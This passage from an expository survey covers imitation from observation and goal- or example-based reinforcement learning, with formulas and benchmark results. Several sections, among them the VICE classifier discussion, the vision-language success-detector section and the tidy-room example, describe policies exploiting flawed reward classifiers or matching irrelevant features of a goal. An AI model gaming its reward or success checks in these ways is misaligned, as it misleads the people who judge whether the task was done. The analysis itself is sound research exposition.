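4. It runs behaviour cloning on the demonstrator's states and the inferred actions.

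The learner can then try out its new policy, refit the model to what happens, and repeat the last two steps.

The learner can do its random practice before any demonstration. If the model covers only the learner's own body, such as the joints of a robot arm, the learner can reuse it for other tasks. In simulation, 5,000 steps of practice were enough for an arm that reaches for a target, and 500,000 for Ant, a four-legged robot. GAIL and an apprenticeship learning method, which were both given the demonstrator's actions, needed at least 40 times as much interaction to perform as well.

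BCO has a weakness, however, which Sun and colleagues explain with Bayes' rule. The probability that an agent with policy $\pi$ took action $a$ between $s$ and $s'$ is

$$P_\pi(a \mid s, s') = \frac{P(s' \mid s, a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_b P(s' \mid s, b)\,\pi(b \mid s)}.$$

The answer depends on the agent's policy as well as on the dynamics. The learner needs the formula with the demonstrator's policy in it, but it learns the version with its own policy from its own practice.

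Suppose a camera photographs the courier at the edge of the flower bed and again at the door, with a clock in view. The courier takes the short cut on only 20% of mornings and arrives on time on 66%. A learner that has practised both routes equally often finds that 60% of its punctual arrivals and 20% of its late ones came by the short cut. BCO labels each morning with the more probable route, so it labels every punctual morning "short cut" and every late morning "path", and the cloned policy takes the short cut 66% of the time. Refitting the model doesn't change these labels. If the learner used the probabilities as fractional labels, the first round would give 46%, and further rounds on data from the newest policy would approach the correct 20%. This works because the learner knows from practice how reliable each route is, which an observer must know to infer the courier's habits from punctuality.

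When only one action can lead from $s$ to $s'$, the formula gives that action probability 1 under any policy that ever makes this transition, so the learner's own policy doesn't affect the result. But random practice may still never reach the states that a skilled demonstrator visits. For example, a robot that has only flailed on the ground has little data on which torques keep a running robot upright.

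### Matching transitions with a classifier

A learner can also imitate without guessing the demonstrator's actions at all. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019), the classifier from GAIL looks at pairs of successive states instead of states and actions. The method, GAIfO, alternates between two updates. It trains the classifier $D$ to give values near 1 for the learner's transitions and near 0 for the demonstrator's. It then improves the learner's policy by reinforcement learning with the reward $-\log D(s,s')$, which is high when the classifier takes the learner's step for one of the demonstrator's. Together, the updates aim to solve

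$$\min_{\pi} \max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log D(s,s')\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\big[\log\big(1 - D(s,s')\big)\big],$$

where $\tilde\pi$ is the demonstrator's policy. For a fixed learner, the best classifier outputs

$$D(s,s') = \frac{d_\pi(s,s')}{d_\pi(s,s') + d_{\tilde\pi}(s,s')},$$

where $d(s,s')$ is how often an agent moves from $s$ to $s'$. This is 1/2 everywhere when the two agents make every transition equally often, and the classifier can then do no better than guess.

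The classifier needs pairs of consecutive states because single states do not show direction. Someone running clockwise round a track visits the same places as someone running anticlockwise. But matching pairs requires a learner that can make the same transitions, which a slow robot imitating a fast one may not be able to do. For such cases, Burnwal and colleagues describe methods that match only how often the agents visit each state, but these methods again cannot distinguish the two directions.

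Unlike BCO, GAIfO does most of its practice after it receives the demonstration, and it has to practice again for every new task. But it learns from the states its own policy reaches, so it can correct its mistakes there.

### What the missing actions cost

How much does GAIfO lose by ignoring actions? Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, give an exact answer in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

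$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

which is zero when the distributions $p$ and $q$ are equal and positive otherwise. Let $\hat d$ and $\tilde d$ be the occupancy measures of the learner and the demonstrator. If both face the same dynamics, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat d(s,a) \,\|\, \tilde d(s,a)\big) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat d(s,s') \,\|\, \tilde d(s,s')\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat d(a \mid s,s') \,\|\, \tilde d(a \mid s,s')\big),$$

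where the last term is an average over the learner's transitions.

The proof uses the chain rule for probabilities to factor the frequency of a triple $(s,a,s')$ in two ways. First, the learner's frequency is $\hat d(s,a)\,P(s' \mid s,a)$, and the demonstrator's is $\tilde d(s,a)\,P(s' \mid s,a)$. The dynamics cancel in the ratio, so the divergence over triples equals the left-hand side. Second, the learner's frequency is $\hat d(s,s')\,\hat d(a \mid s,s')$, and the demonstrator's factors the same way. The logarithm of the ratio is then a sum of two logarithms, whose averages are the terms on the right.

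GAIL tries to reduce the left-hand side, while GAIfO tries to reduce only the divergence over transitions, although both use a symmetric variant of this type of divergence. GAIfO leaves out the disagreement between the two agents' inverse dynamics, and recordings of states contain no information about it.

For example, suppose the courier can open the garden gate by hand or kick it open, and the camera shows only that the courier has gone through. The courier uses a hand 90% of the time, while the learner uses hand and foot equally. Their transitions match perfectly. Counting only this decision, the divergence over states and actions is

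$$0.5 \log \frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \log \frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51,$$

and all of it comes from the inverse dynamics.

The inverse dynamics term is zero if each possible transition has only one action that can cause it. Yang and colleagues checked this in a grid world where they varied the number of ways to move to the next square, such as walking or jumping. When there was only one way, GAIL and GAIfO earned the same reward. As the number of ways increased, GAIfO fell further behind GAIL.

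Whether the difference matters depends on the reward function. If rewards depend only on states, two agents with the same transitions earn the same return, so the learner loses nothing by kicking the gate. If the reward function also penalises kicking, the learner can't optimise for that without further assumptions, because the recording doesn't show which action the demonstrator preferred (Kidambi, Chang and Sun, 2021, *MobILE*).

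For many robots, the term may be close to zero. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Guaranteed Almost Equivalence between Imitation Learning from Observation and Demonstration*, start from the standard equation of motion

$$M(q)\,\ddot q + C(q,\dot q)\,\dot q + G(q) = u,$$

where $q$ gives the positions of the joints, $u$ the torques on them, and $M$, $C$ and $G$ describe inertia, rotational effects and gravity. Two successive states, each with positions and speeds, determine the acceleration $\ddot q$ and therefore the torques. Cheng and colleagues present their condition as much weaker than the one Yang and colleagues need, but both amount to one action per possible transition. It fails for the robot hands that Yang and colleagues describe, where countless combinations of forces produce the same change of pose.

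Early experiments nevertheless found a large gap between learners with and without actions. These are average returns from Yang and colleagues' tests on three simulated robots:

| Method | Sees actions | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BCO | No | 1,266 | 4,557 | 562 |
| GAIfO with single states | No | 1,023 | 2,897 | −5,062 |
| GAIfO | No | 1,021 | 3,955 | −1,415 |
| GAIfO with a bonus for randomness | No | 3,301 | 5,699 | 2,800 |
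| GAIL | Yes | 3,250 | 6,279 | 5,509 |
| Demonstrator | – | 3,646 | 5,989 | 5,747 |

Yang and colleagues introduced the bonus. They prove that once the transitions match, the inverse dynamics term is at most a constant minus the entropy of the learner's states and actions, so more varied behaviour lowers the bound. But if Cheng and colleagues are right, that term was already small for these robots, and the bonus probably helped by making the learner explore.

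Later results support the view that GAIfO's problem was mostly inefficient learning. *Off-Policy Imitation Learning from Observations* (2021) tests DAC, a relative of GAIL that reuses old practice data, with and without the demonstrator's actions. Replacing those actions with the demonstrator's next states lowered DAC's return from 5,424 to 4,921 on Ant and from 4,131 to 3,033 on a walking robot, but slightly raised it on HalfCheetah. The paper's own method reached 5,784 on Ant without the demonstrator's actions, compared with 5,545 for the demonstrator. Another method returned 3,487 on Ant with real actions but only 75 with inferred ones, so for these robots, badly inferred actions did more harm than leaving the actions out.

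### Why the learner has to experiment

Sun and colleagues gave the first efficiency guarantee for imitation from observation that doesn't depend on the number of possible observations, which matters when the observations are images. Their algorithm, FAIL, learns a separate policy for each step, starting with the first. To learn the policy for step $h$, it runs the policies it has already learned, takes a random action, and records the next observation. It then uses these records to choose the policy whose next observations would be most similar to the demonstrator's at step $h+1$. To measure similarity, it finds the test function in a set $\mathcal{F}$ whose average differs most between the learner and the demonstrator.

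Let $J$ be the expected cost of a policy, where the cost lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the last observation. With probability at least $1-\delta$, FAIL finds a policy $\hat\pi$ with

$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\tilde\pi) \le H^2 \varepsilon + H^2 \varepsilon_{\mathrm{be}},$$

up to constant factors, after a number of its own attempts on the order of

$$\frac{H|A|}{\varepsilon^2} \log \frac{|\Pi||\mathcal{F}|}{\delta},$$

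where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\Pi$ the set of policies the learner considers for each step. Keeping the $H^2\varepsilon$ part of the loss fixed as attempts get longer requires $\varepsilon$ to shrink like $1/H^2$, so the bound on the number of attempts grows like $H^5$.

The guarantee assumes that $\Pi$ contains the demonstrator's policy, that $\mathcal{F}$ contains the function giving the demonstrator's expected final cost from each observation, and that the learner can solve the optimisation problem at each step. The error $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{be}}$ depends on whether $\mathcal{F}$ is rich enough to approximate the average of any test function over what the demonstrator would observe next. For each test function, the approximation error is averaged over the observations the two agents encounter, and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{be}}$ is the largest of these averages. More data doesn't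 reduce $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{be}}$.

If $\mathcal{F}$ contained every possible function, this error would disappear, but learning would be impossible. Two sets of photographs of the same street have no photograph in common, so a test that can identify individual photographs will always distinguish the sets, even if the same agent took both. Sun and colleagues show that the error disappears in some cases, for example when the dynamics and the demonstrator's policy change smoothly with the observations and $\mathcal{F}$ contains suitably smooth functions. It also disappears if the learner can ask the demonstrator to take over for one step from any observation, which also reduces the factor $H^2$ to $H$.

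In experiments, FAIL clearly beat GAIL without actions on two 50-step reaching tasks scored only on arriving at the target. On a 100-step swimming task, GAIL without actions sometimes did better.

FAIL takes random actions because the demonstrations don't show what the learner's own actions do. Suppose the garden gate has a keypad with 100 possible codes, and the camera shows the gate opening but not the keys. No number of recordings would reveal the code, so the learner has to try codes until the gate opens. Kidambi and colleagues study a noisy version, in which the right action only succeeds more often than the others. They prove that over $T$ attempts, any learner can lose a total on the order of $\sqrt{|A|T}$ compared with the demonstrator, even with infinitely many demonstrations. When the actions are recorded, the amount of data behaviour cloning needs grows only with the logarithm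 of $|A|$.

It also matters how the learner experiments. If it simply picks a random action every so often, its total loss in such problems can grow like $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt{T}$. Kidambi and colleagues' algorithm, MobILE, therefore directs its experiments towards what it doesn't yet know. It fits a model $\hat P$ of the forward dynamics, which, unlike an inverse model, doesn't depend on anyone's policy. It then solves

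$$\min_{\pi} \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi, \hat P}\big[f(s) - b(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\big[f(s)\big].$$

The test function $f$ penalises the learner for visiting states more often than the demonstrator does. The bonus $b(s,a)$ is large where the model is uncertain, which cancels the penalty there. The learner can therefore explore unfamiliar states but must match the demonstrator in familiar ones. In practice, the bonus is computed by training two models on the same data and measuring how much their predictions differ.

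With finitely many states, the expected loss of the best policy that MobILE finds in $T$ attempts is at most on the order of

$$\frac{H^3 |S| \sqrt{|A|}}{\sqrt{T}} + H \sqrt{\frac{\log |\mathcal{F}|}{N}},$$

leaving out some logarithmic factors, where $N$ is the number of recorded demonstrator states. Only practice reduces the first part, and only demonstrations reduce the second. The bound allows random dynamics, demonstrators that randomise, and several actions with the same effect, but it requires a cost that depends only on states.

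With ten demonstrations, MobILE reached 101% of the demonstrator's score on a reaching task, 111% on Hopper and 97.5% on a walking robot, counting the best policy from each run. Without the bonus, it learned more slowly or failed to match the demonstrator. Behaviour cloning did about as well as MobILE when the dynamics were deterministic, but when they were random, it failed on a pole-balancing task that MobILE solved.

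### When the observer has its own reward

A learner may want something different from the agent it watches. *Implicit imitation*, which Bob Price and Craig Boutilier developed, covers this case. The observer, with its own reward function $R$, estimates how often the other agent, the mentor, moves from $s$ to each next state, $\hat P_m(s' \mid s)$, and values a state by

$$V(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max\Big\{ \max_a \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'),\; \sum_{s'} \hat P_m(s' \mid s)\,V(s') \Big\}.$$

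The observer can learn from the mentor without knowing which actions it took. As long as one of the observer's own actions has the same effect, it can do at least as well as the mentor's transitions allow. An observer that has seen the courier go through the gate knows that some code opens it. If the garden has apples and the observer wants one, it can judge whether searching for the code is worthwhile. Otherwise, it can ignore the mentor, whose aims may differ from its own.

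### Latent actions from video

BCO must learn the dynamics through practice before it can use a demonstration. *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (Edwards, Sahni and colleagues, 2019) reverses this order. Its method, ILPO, first sorts the demonstrator's transitions into types, called *latent actions*, and later learns which real action produces each type.

A network $G(s,z)$ predicts how the state will change for each latent action $z$. For each recorded change $\Delta_t = s_{t+1} - s_t$, training corrects only the closest prediction, by minimising

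$$\min_z \|\Delta_t - G(s_t, z)\|^2.$$

If an agent moves either one square left or one square right, a single prediction would fall between the two, close to no movement, which never happens. With two latent actions, one can represent "left" and the other "right". At the same time, ILPO learns a policy $\pi(z \mid s)$ over latent actions, choosing the probabilities so that the weighted average of the predictions is close to the next state.

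The learner then takes some real actions. After each one, it finds the latent action whose prediction is closest to what happened, and trains a second network to predict the real action from that latent action and the state. To imitate, it picks the most likely latent action and takes the real action that the second network predicts for it.

ILPO matched the demonstrator on two simple control tasks after fewer than 100 steps of practice, though it had 50,000 of the demonstrator's states to learn from. On the video game CoinRun, it beat BCO but didn't match the demonstrator, and in some runs it learned nothing. The method assumes deterministic dynamics and a small set of discrete actions.

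Its successors work with larger models and continuous movements. LAPO, from 2023, trains two networks together. One infers a latent action from two successive images, and the other predicts the second image from the first image and the latent action. The latent action is too small to hold a whole image, so it must summarise what changed. A policy then learns to predict latent actions from images, and a small decoder, trained on a few recordings with real actions, turns the policy's predictions into commands. LAPA, a related model, learned latent actions only from videos of people handling objects, and still outperformed a robot model pre-trained on demonstrations with recorded actions.

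A summary of what changed may not describe what the agent did. Suppose the courier's choice of route affects 40 pixels and a passing bus affects 400. If the latent action can hold only one bit, recording the bus's direction improves the prediction more than recording the courier's route. Shrinking the latent action to make it keep only the essentials may therefore discard the courier's choice and keep the bus's direction.

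In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) tested this on four simulated robots with videos playing behind them, a shaking camera and changing colours. They collected 5,000 recordings per robot and revealed the real actions in at most 128 of them, about 2.5%. LAPO did worse than cloning the behaviour in those 128.

Nikulin and colleagues then modified LAPO to make LAOM, which compares images up to ten steps apart, predicts a compressed description instead of every pixel, and has latent actions with 8,192 numbers instead of 128. A simple linear model could recover the real actions from these latent actions eight times as accurately. But the robots' performance only doubled, and was little better than cloning the 128 recordings. They suggest that the larger latent actions contain the real action along with most of what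 else is happening, so some of the policy's training is wasted on predicting the background.

Using the same 128 recordings while learning the latent actions, instead of only afterwards, helped much more. Performance rose to more than four times its previous level on average, and reached 44% of what cloning achieves with all 5,000 sets of actions. With this supervision, shrinking the latent actions from 8,192 numbers to 64 reduced performance by 16%, compared with 63% without it. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers used the hidden actions to tune the latent action methods.

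Even with supervision, the models still encoded the background. When Nikulin and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the images from the models' internal representations, the background videos reappeared. They didn't reappear for an inverse dynamics model trained on real actions, whose training rewards only information that helps identify the action. The latent action models also didn't transfer well between robots with different bodies. After learning from recordings of three robots, they did no better on the fourth than a model trained from scratch to clone its labelled recordings, which is discouraging for efforts to teach robots from videos of people.

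*Segment to Focus* (2026) agrees about the problem but objects to using recorded actions to solve it, since latent actions were meant to make them unnecessary. It divides each scene into what the agent controls and everything else, and defines a good latent action as one that captures only changes in the part the agent controls. The paper aims to learn such latent actions from videos with distractions, without any recorded actions at that stage, so the learner needs another way to tell which part of the picture is the agent.

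## Using an observed outcome as a goal for practice

A learner that can practise can take the observed outcome as a goal and find its own way to reach it, without following the demonstrator's steps. For example, a robot given a photograph of a parcel on a doorstep doesn't need to know how the courier crossed the garden, and it may move on wheels rather than legs. But it needs a way to judge which of its own actions make that outcome more likely, and the photograph provides no reward for partial progress.

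### Replacing the reward with examples of success

Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) call this problem *example-based control* in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*. The learner gets a set of *success examples* instead of a reward function. These are states where someone has already done the task, such as observations of an open drawer. The person supplying the examples can use two arms to produce them even if the robot has only one, or can find pictures on the internet.

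Let $e=1$ mean that a state solves the task. The learner tries to maximise the discounted probability of future success,

$$u_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{\Delta \ge 0} \gamma^\Delta\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[p(e=1 \mid s_{t+\Delta}) \,\big|\, s_t = s,\, a_t = a\big].$$

This is the probability of finding the task solved at a random future moment, where nearer moments are more likely. Separating the first term of the sum from the rest gives

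$$u_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p(e=1 \mid s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[u_\pi(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action that the policy takes there. The equation has the same form as the one for the value of a policy, with the chance that $s$ solves the task in place of the reward.

For example, suppose a delivery robot can cross the flower bed in one step, with a 20% chance of losing the parcel, or take the path, which needs three steps and never fails. A delivered parcel stays on the doorstep. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the short cut scores $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ and the path scores $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$, so the robot takes the path. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the scores are 0.64 and 0.51, so it takes the short cut. The photograph doesn't specify $\gamma$, so the designer has to decide how much speed matters.

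The learner doesn't know $p(e=1 \mid s)$, so it can't use the equation directly. It trains a classifier $C(s,a)$ to distinguish state-action pairs that lead to success from pairs in general. If training weights the success pairs by the overall probability of future success and the general pairs by 1, the best classifier outputs $u_\pi/(1+u_\pi)$, and its odds, $C/(1-C)$, equal $u_\pi$.

The learner has no list of pairs that lead to success either, but it can build a substitute from the recursive equation. It maximises

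$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s^*}\big[\log C(s^*,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')}\big[\gamma w \log C(s,a) + \log(1 - C(s,a))\big],$$

where $s^*$ is a success example, paired with an action the current policy would take there, and $w$ is the classifier's own average odds at the next step. The first term pushes $C$ towards 1 at the examples, and the last pushes it towards 0 everywhere the learner goes. The middle term passes success back from each state to the one before it. The policy learns to choose actions with a high $C$, collects more experience, and the cycle repeats. The method is called recursive classification of examples, or RCE.

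Replacing $p(e=1 \mid s)$ with examples requires an assumption, which Bayes' rule makes visible:

$$p(e=1 \mid s) = \frac{p_U(s \mid e=1)\; p_U(e=1)}{p_U(s)}.$$

Here $p_U$ describes the states that the person who supplied the examples visits. RCE can leave out the overall success rate $p_U(e=1)$, since it scales every score equally. But $p_U(s)$ matters, and we can't work it out from the examples, because with successes alone we can't separate how often someone tries a thing from how well it works. The courier firm that published only its punctual deliveries caused the same difficulty.

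RCE assumes that the person visits each state as often as it occurs in the learner's own data. In an example from Eysenbach and colleagues where this goes wrong, a person tidying up mostly uses the shelf at eye level, while a robot mostly moves around near the floor. The robot would conclude that high shelves are more satisfactory, when they are only more convenient for the person. A cautious alternative is to plan for the worst possible $p_U(s)$, the distribution of states the person visits. The learner then has to reach many of the examples and not only the easiest ones, which protects it if some of them are mislabelled.

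### Learning a reward first

A more obvious approach is to train a classifier to tell success examples from other states, then use its output as a reward for ordinary reinforcement learning. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, point out that the policy can exploit such a classifier, just as it can exploit a badly designed reward.

This happens because the classifier has to be right only about the states in its training data. If the negative examples come from a robot moving at random, they include few of the states that a more capable robot can reach, and the classifier's output there could be anything. Reinforcement learning then searches those states for the highest output. Even rare errors are a problem, because the search favours states where the output is too high.

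Fu and colleagues' method, VICE, keeps retraining the classifier with the current policy's states as negative examples. If the policy reaches states that the classifier wrongly labels as successes, those states become negative examples in the next round of training, which lowers their reward. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five runs, for the version of VICE that aims at success at every step. The last column is for a learner that gets a true reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere.

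| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point moving through a maze, from images | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged "ant" walking to a spot 3 metres away | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Robot arm pushing an object, from images | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the ant barely left its starting point. VICE also did better than training on the true signal on two tasks, probably because that signal stays the same until the learner happens to succeed, while the classifier's output can rise as the learner gets closer. In the maze, results varied so much between runs that VICE's advantage over the fixed classifier is uncertain.

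With VICE, the user specifies whether the event should happen at every step, at a particular step, or at least once, because success examples don't contain this information. In a test with a simulated running robot, the robot's closest distance to its target was 0.97 when success was required at least once and 2.01 when it was required at every step, although the average distances were almost equal.

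RCE needs no separate reward, but its classifier can also make mistakes. It has some of the same protection as VICE, because states from the learner's own practice keep lowering scores that are wrongly high. Eysenbach and colleagues compared RCE with VICE and several related methods on seven simulated manipulation tasks, with 200 success examples for each task. RCE did best on all seven. It learned to pick objects out of a bin and to hammer a nail, two tasks on which no other method made any progress. The strongest competitor, SQIL, which gives a reward of 1 to the examples and 0 to everything else, made progress only on the two easiest tasks.

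RCE fails when the examples are complete expert trajectories, presumably because it then treats the starting position as a success. Its probabilities are badly calibrated even when the policy works. Neither RCE nor the competing methods worked on image-based versions of the harder tasks.

### Why a contrastive score measures the chance of arriving

RCE learns one task from many examples. In *goal-conditioned reinforcement learning*, the policy takes the desired state $g$ as an input and should be able to reach any state. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, train such a policy through a guessing game about the learner's own past.

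Take a recorded state and action, then jump ahead in the same attempt by a random number of steps, drawn with the weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^\Delta$. The state found there is a positive example. A future state from some other, randomly chosen moment is a negative example. A network has to tell which is which from the score

$$f(s,a,g) = \phi(s,a)^\top \psi(g),$$

where $\phi$ and $\psi$ turn their inputs into lists of numbers called *representations*. The score is high when the two representations point the same way. Every state the learner reaches serves as a goal for the steps before it, as in hindsight relabelling.

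With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the best possible guess that $g$ is a positive has probability

$$\frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g \mid s,a) + p(g)},$$

where $p(g \mid s,a)$ is the discounted frequency of $g$ after $s$ and $a$, and $p(g)$ is its frequency among future states in general. The network turns its score into a probability by the formula $1/(1+e^{-f})$. Setting the two expressions equal gives

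$$f(s,a,g) = \log \frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)}.$$

If the doorstep makes up 2% of what follows one action, 1% of what follows another and 0.5% of the data overall, the scores are $\log 4$ and $\log 2$. The denominator, here 0.5%, is the same for every action, so the action with the highest score is also the most likely to lead to $g$.

The data come from attempts at many different goals, so the score measures how likely an action was to lead to $g$ in past behaviour, whichever goal the agent was pursuing. An action that would work well for an agent pursuing $g$ can score poorly if past attempts that included it usually went on to a different outcome. The 2022 paper proves convergence only for a variant that discards some training examples because of this problem.

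### One goal and no other help

Such a policy usually practises on easy goals before hard ones. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) instead gave a simulated robot arm one observation of the finished task, such as a lid resting on its box, as its goal in every attempt. The arm received no rewards, demonstrations or subgoals.

This worked better than they expected. A random policy never succeeded in 75 million steps on any of the three arm tasks, or in 40 million steps on a spiral maze. The scores for the goal would be meaningless until the first success, and nothing in the method explicitly encourages exploration. The first success still came, on average, after 3,197 attempts for the lid, 9,329 for moving a block between bins, 15,895 for putting a peg in a hole, and 11,724 for the maze. Along the way, the arm learned to move its hand, then to nudge the object,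 and then to pick it up.

Practice on the single hard goal worked better than practice on a range of goals that people had graded by difficulty. One other algorithm in the same setting solved the maze by proposing its own subgoals, but the rest rarely reached the goal, even with a reward that rose as the arm got closer. The method worked much less well when Liu and colleagues computed the score with a single network instead of the product of two representations.

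Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, offer an explanation. If training makes $\phi(s,a)$ equal to the average representation of the states that follow, then

$$\phi(s,a)^\top \psi(g) = \mathbb{E}\big[\psi(s_f)^\top \psi(g)\big],$$

where $s_f$ is a future state. The learner therefore behaves as if it got a reward for visiting states whose representations resemble the goal's. At first all representations are nearly alike, so every place looks promising. States that the learner visits without finding the goal lose their resemblance to it, which drives the learner elsewhere. Once it finds the goal, the states on the successful route become more goal-like and it starts to repeat that route.

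Some direct tests support the explanation. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the same pattern appeared with a table of one representation per state instead of a neural network. Learning took about 100 times as much practice when the table stored a separate score for each pair of states. When the researchers gave a patch of a maze the goal's representation, the agent often made a detour through it, even on attempts that ended at the real goal. So this kind of learner pursues states whose representations are similar to the goal's, which may not be what the person who supplied the goal had in mind.

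### Larger networks and longer tasks

Reinforcement learning usually uses networks of two to five layers. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained contrastive learners with up to 1,024 layers. Deeper networks spent 2 to 5 times as long at the goal as the usual four-layer ones in manipulation tasks, and more than 50 times as long in tasks with a simulated humanoid. Depth also changed how they reached the goal. The humanoid fell or threw itself at the target with a 4-layer network, but walked there with a 16-layer one. In a maze, a 256-layer network learned to vault over a wall that blocked the way. All of these behaviours count as solutions because the goal specifies only a place to reach.

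A goal also doesn't specify whether the learner should stay there after reaching it. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) starts from a method that predicts when the learner will first reach its goal and then minimises that time. A humanoid trained this way lunges at the target and falls over on arrival. The paper therefore counts the goal as reached only after the learner has matched it for several steps in a row. The resulting learner did as well as deep contrastive learners on manipulation tasks, and 2 to 8 times better on long locomotion tasks with stable bodies, such as the four-legged ant in a maze. The change may not explain the locomotion gain, because the original method also did well in one of the ant mazes.

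*Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son and colleagues, 2026) extended contrastive learning to tasks with many stages. Its method, C-Slerp, puts all representations on a sphere and picks intermediate targets along an arc from the present state to the goal, after a learned rotation that accounts for the direction of time. It updates the number of targets during the task, so a nearly finished tower needs fewer. C-Slerp learned to build towers of up to eight cubes from scratch. Two well-known exploration methods built no eight-cube towers in a billion steps, and versions of C-Slerp with a fixed number of targets made little progress.

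These results show that, at least in simulation, a goal alone can be enough for learning long tasks, contrary to earlier expectations. C-Slerp's learner receives exact positions instead of camera images, and it needs so much practice that training would be hard to carry out on a real robot.

### Asking a model whether the attempt succeeded

Outside a simulator, someone or something has to decide whether an attempt reached its goal. Researchers increasingly use vision-language models for this. The models take the instruction and a recording of the attempt, and output "success" or "failure". These outputs can serve as rewards or as outcome labels for a set of recordings.

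*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such detectors on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so guessing gives 0.5. Detectors did well when the answer depended on which object had moved, but badly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully seated. None scored above 0.60 on precise assembly.

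All five detectors that their developers had fine-tuned for this task did worse than their base models. One had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but 79.7% of the attempts in that test set were failures, so always answering "failure" would have scored almost as well. On the balanced set, it answered "failure" for 58 of 60 attempts.

The newer detector in *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) does far better on a familiar model of robot, with a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 new attempts. In unfamiliar laboratories and with unfamiliar robots, the probability that it ranked a random success above a random failure was 0.890, slightly below the 0.900 measured before fine-tuning.

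Even a decent detector can produce unreliable success labels when success is rare. The detector in *Guardian* (2025) recognised 91% of successful executions and 76% of failed ones in its developers' tests. If a robot succeeded in 100 of 1,000 attempts, a detector with those rates would correctly label 91 of the successes but also label 216 of the 900 failures as successes. Only about 30% of the attempts labelled as successes would have succeeded.

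The errors Navasardyan and colleagues found are not random. If they were, a policy that really succeeds with probability $p$ would earn an average reward of $0.24 + 0.67p$, so a better policy would still earn more. Instead, when the evidence was unclear, the model whose reasoning they studied tended to report success. In one recording, a bunch of grapes seemed to be in the gripper from one camera, while two others showed it still on the table, and the model reported a success. A policy that learned to produce this view every time would earn more reward than one that really did the task, as with the fixed classifier. Cropping the pictures to the part that shows the outcome raised the best detector's score only from 0.773 to 0.797, so most of the problem remains.

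### What the goal leaves out

A learner that practises towards an observed outcome can reproduce it with a different body from the demonstrator's, because it does not have to translate the demonstrator's movements into its own. Methods that learned from videos of other robots did poorly at this translation.

Using an observed outcome as a goal doesn't teach the learner how the demonstrator reached it. In Liu and colleagues' bin task, the learner was given the same goal in two runs. In one it learned to push the block against the wall and flick it across, and in the other to lift the block and set it down gently. Only the second method would have been acceptable for an egg. The learner also loses whatever the demonstrator was trying to minimise, and the discount factor takes its place. Side effects count only if they show up in the state that the learner tries to match. A robot that infers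 preferences from Alice's intact vase reasons about what she could have broken, whereas a robot that uses the same room as a goal has no reason to avoid a vase outside the picture.

When a learner sees only an outcome, the hardest missing information to recover is which features of it mattered. Suppose someone gives a household robot a photograph of a tidy living room in which the clock says six and it is dark outside. The person wants the room tidy and doesn't care about the hour. If the robot takes the whole picture as its goal and finishes tidying at ten in the morning, it hasn't reached that goal. Waiting until six would be harmless, but the robot could also draw the curtains and turn the hands of the clock to match the photograph.

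A classifier can do worse if all the success examples show dark rooms and the robot practises only by day. Darkness alone then separates the two sets perfectly, so the robot may close the curtains and leave the mess. VICE would correct this, because dark, untidy rooms would soon appear among the negative examples. But it would still count tidy rooms in daylight as negatives, so the robot could end up tidying the room and closing the curtains. RCE has the same problem, because its formula gives a state that never occurs among the success examples no chance of being a success.

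Including a few daylight pictures reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If 80% of the examples show the room in the evening, because the owner is at work during the day, and the robot practises equally in light and dark, RCE's formula makes a tidy room four times as likely to count as a success in the dark as in daylight.

More generally, if a photograph shows $n$ features that each have two possible values, any subset of them could be what mattered, which leaves $2^n$ explanations. More photographs help if the irrelevant features vary. If an irrelevant feature takes either value with equal probability, the chance that it stays the same in $m$ more photographs is $2^{-m}$, so ten more would expose nearly all such features. But if a feature never varies, for example because the owner only takes photographs after work, even a thousand photographs won't show whether it matters. RCE did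 well in a test where an irrelevant feature varied. The robot had to reach for a red object whose size changed from one attempt to the next. It couldn't reproduce any of its examples exactly, but it learned to reach for the object at any size.

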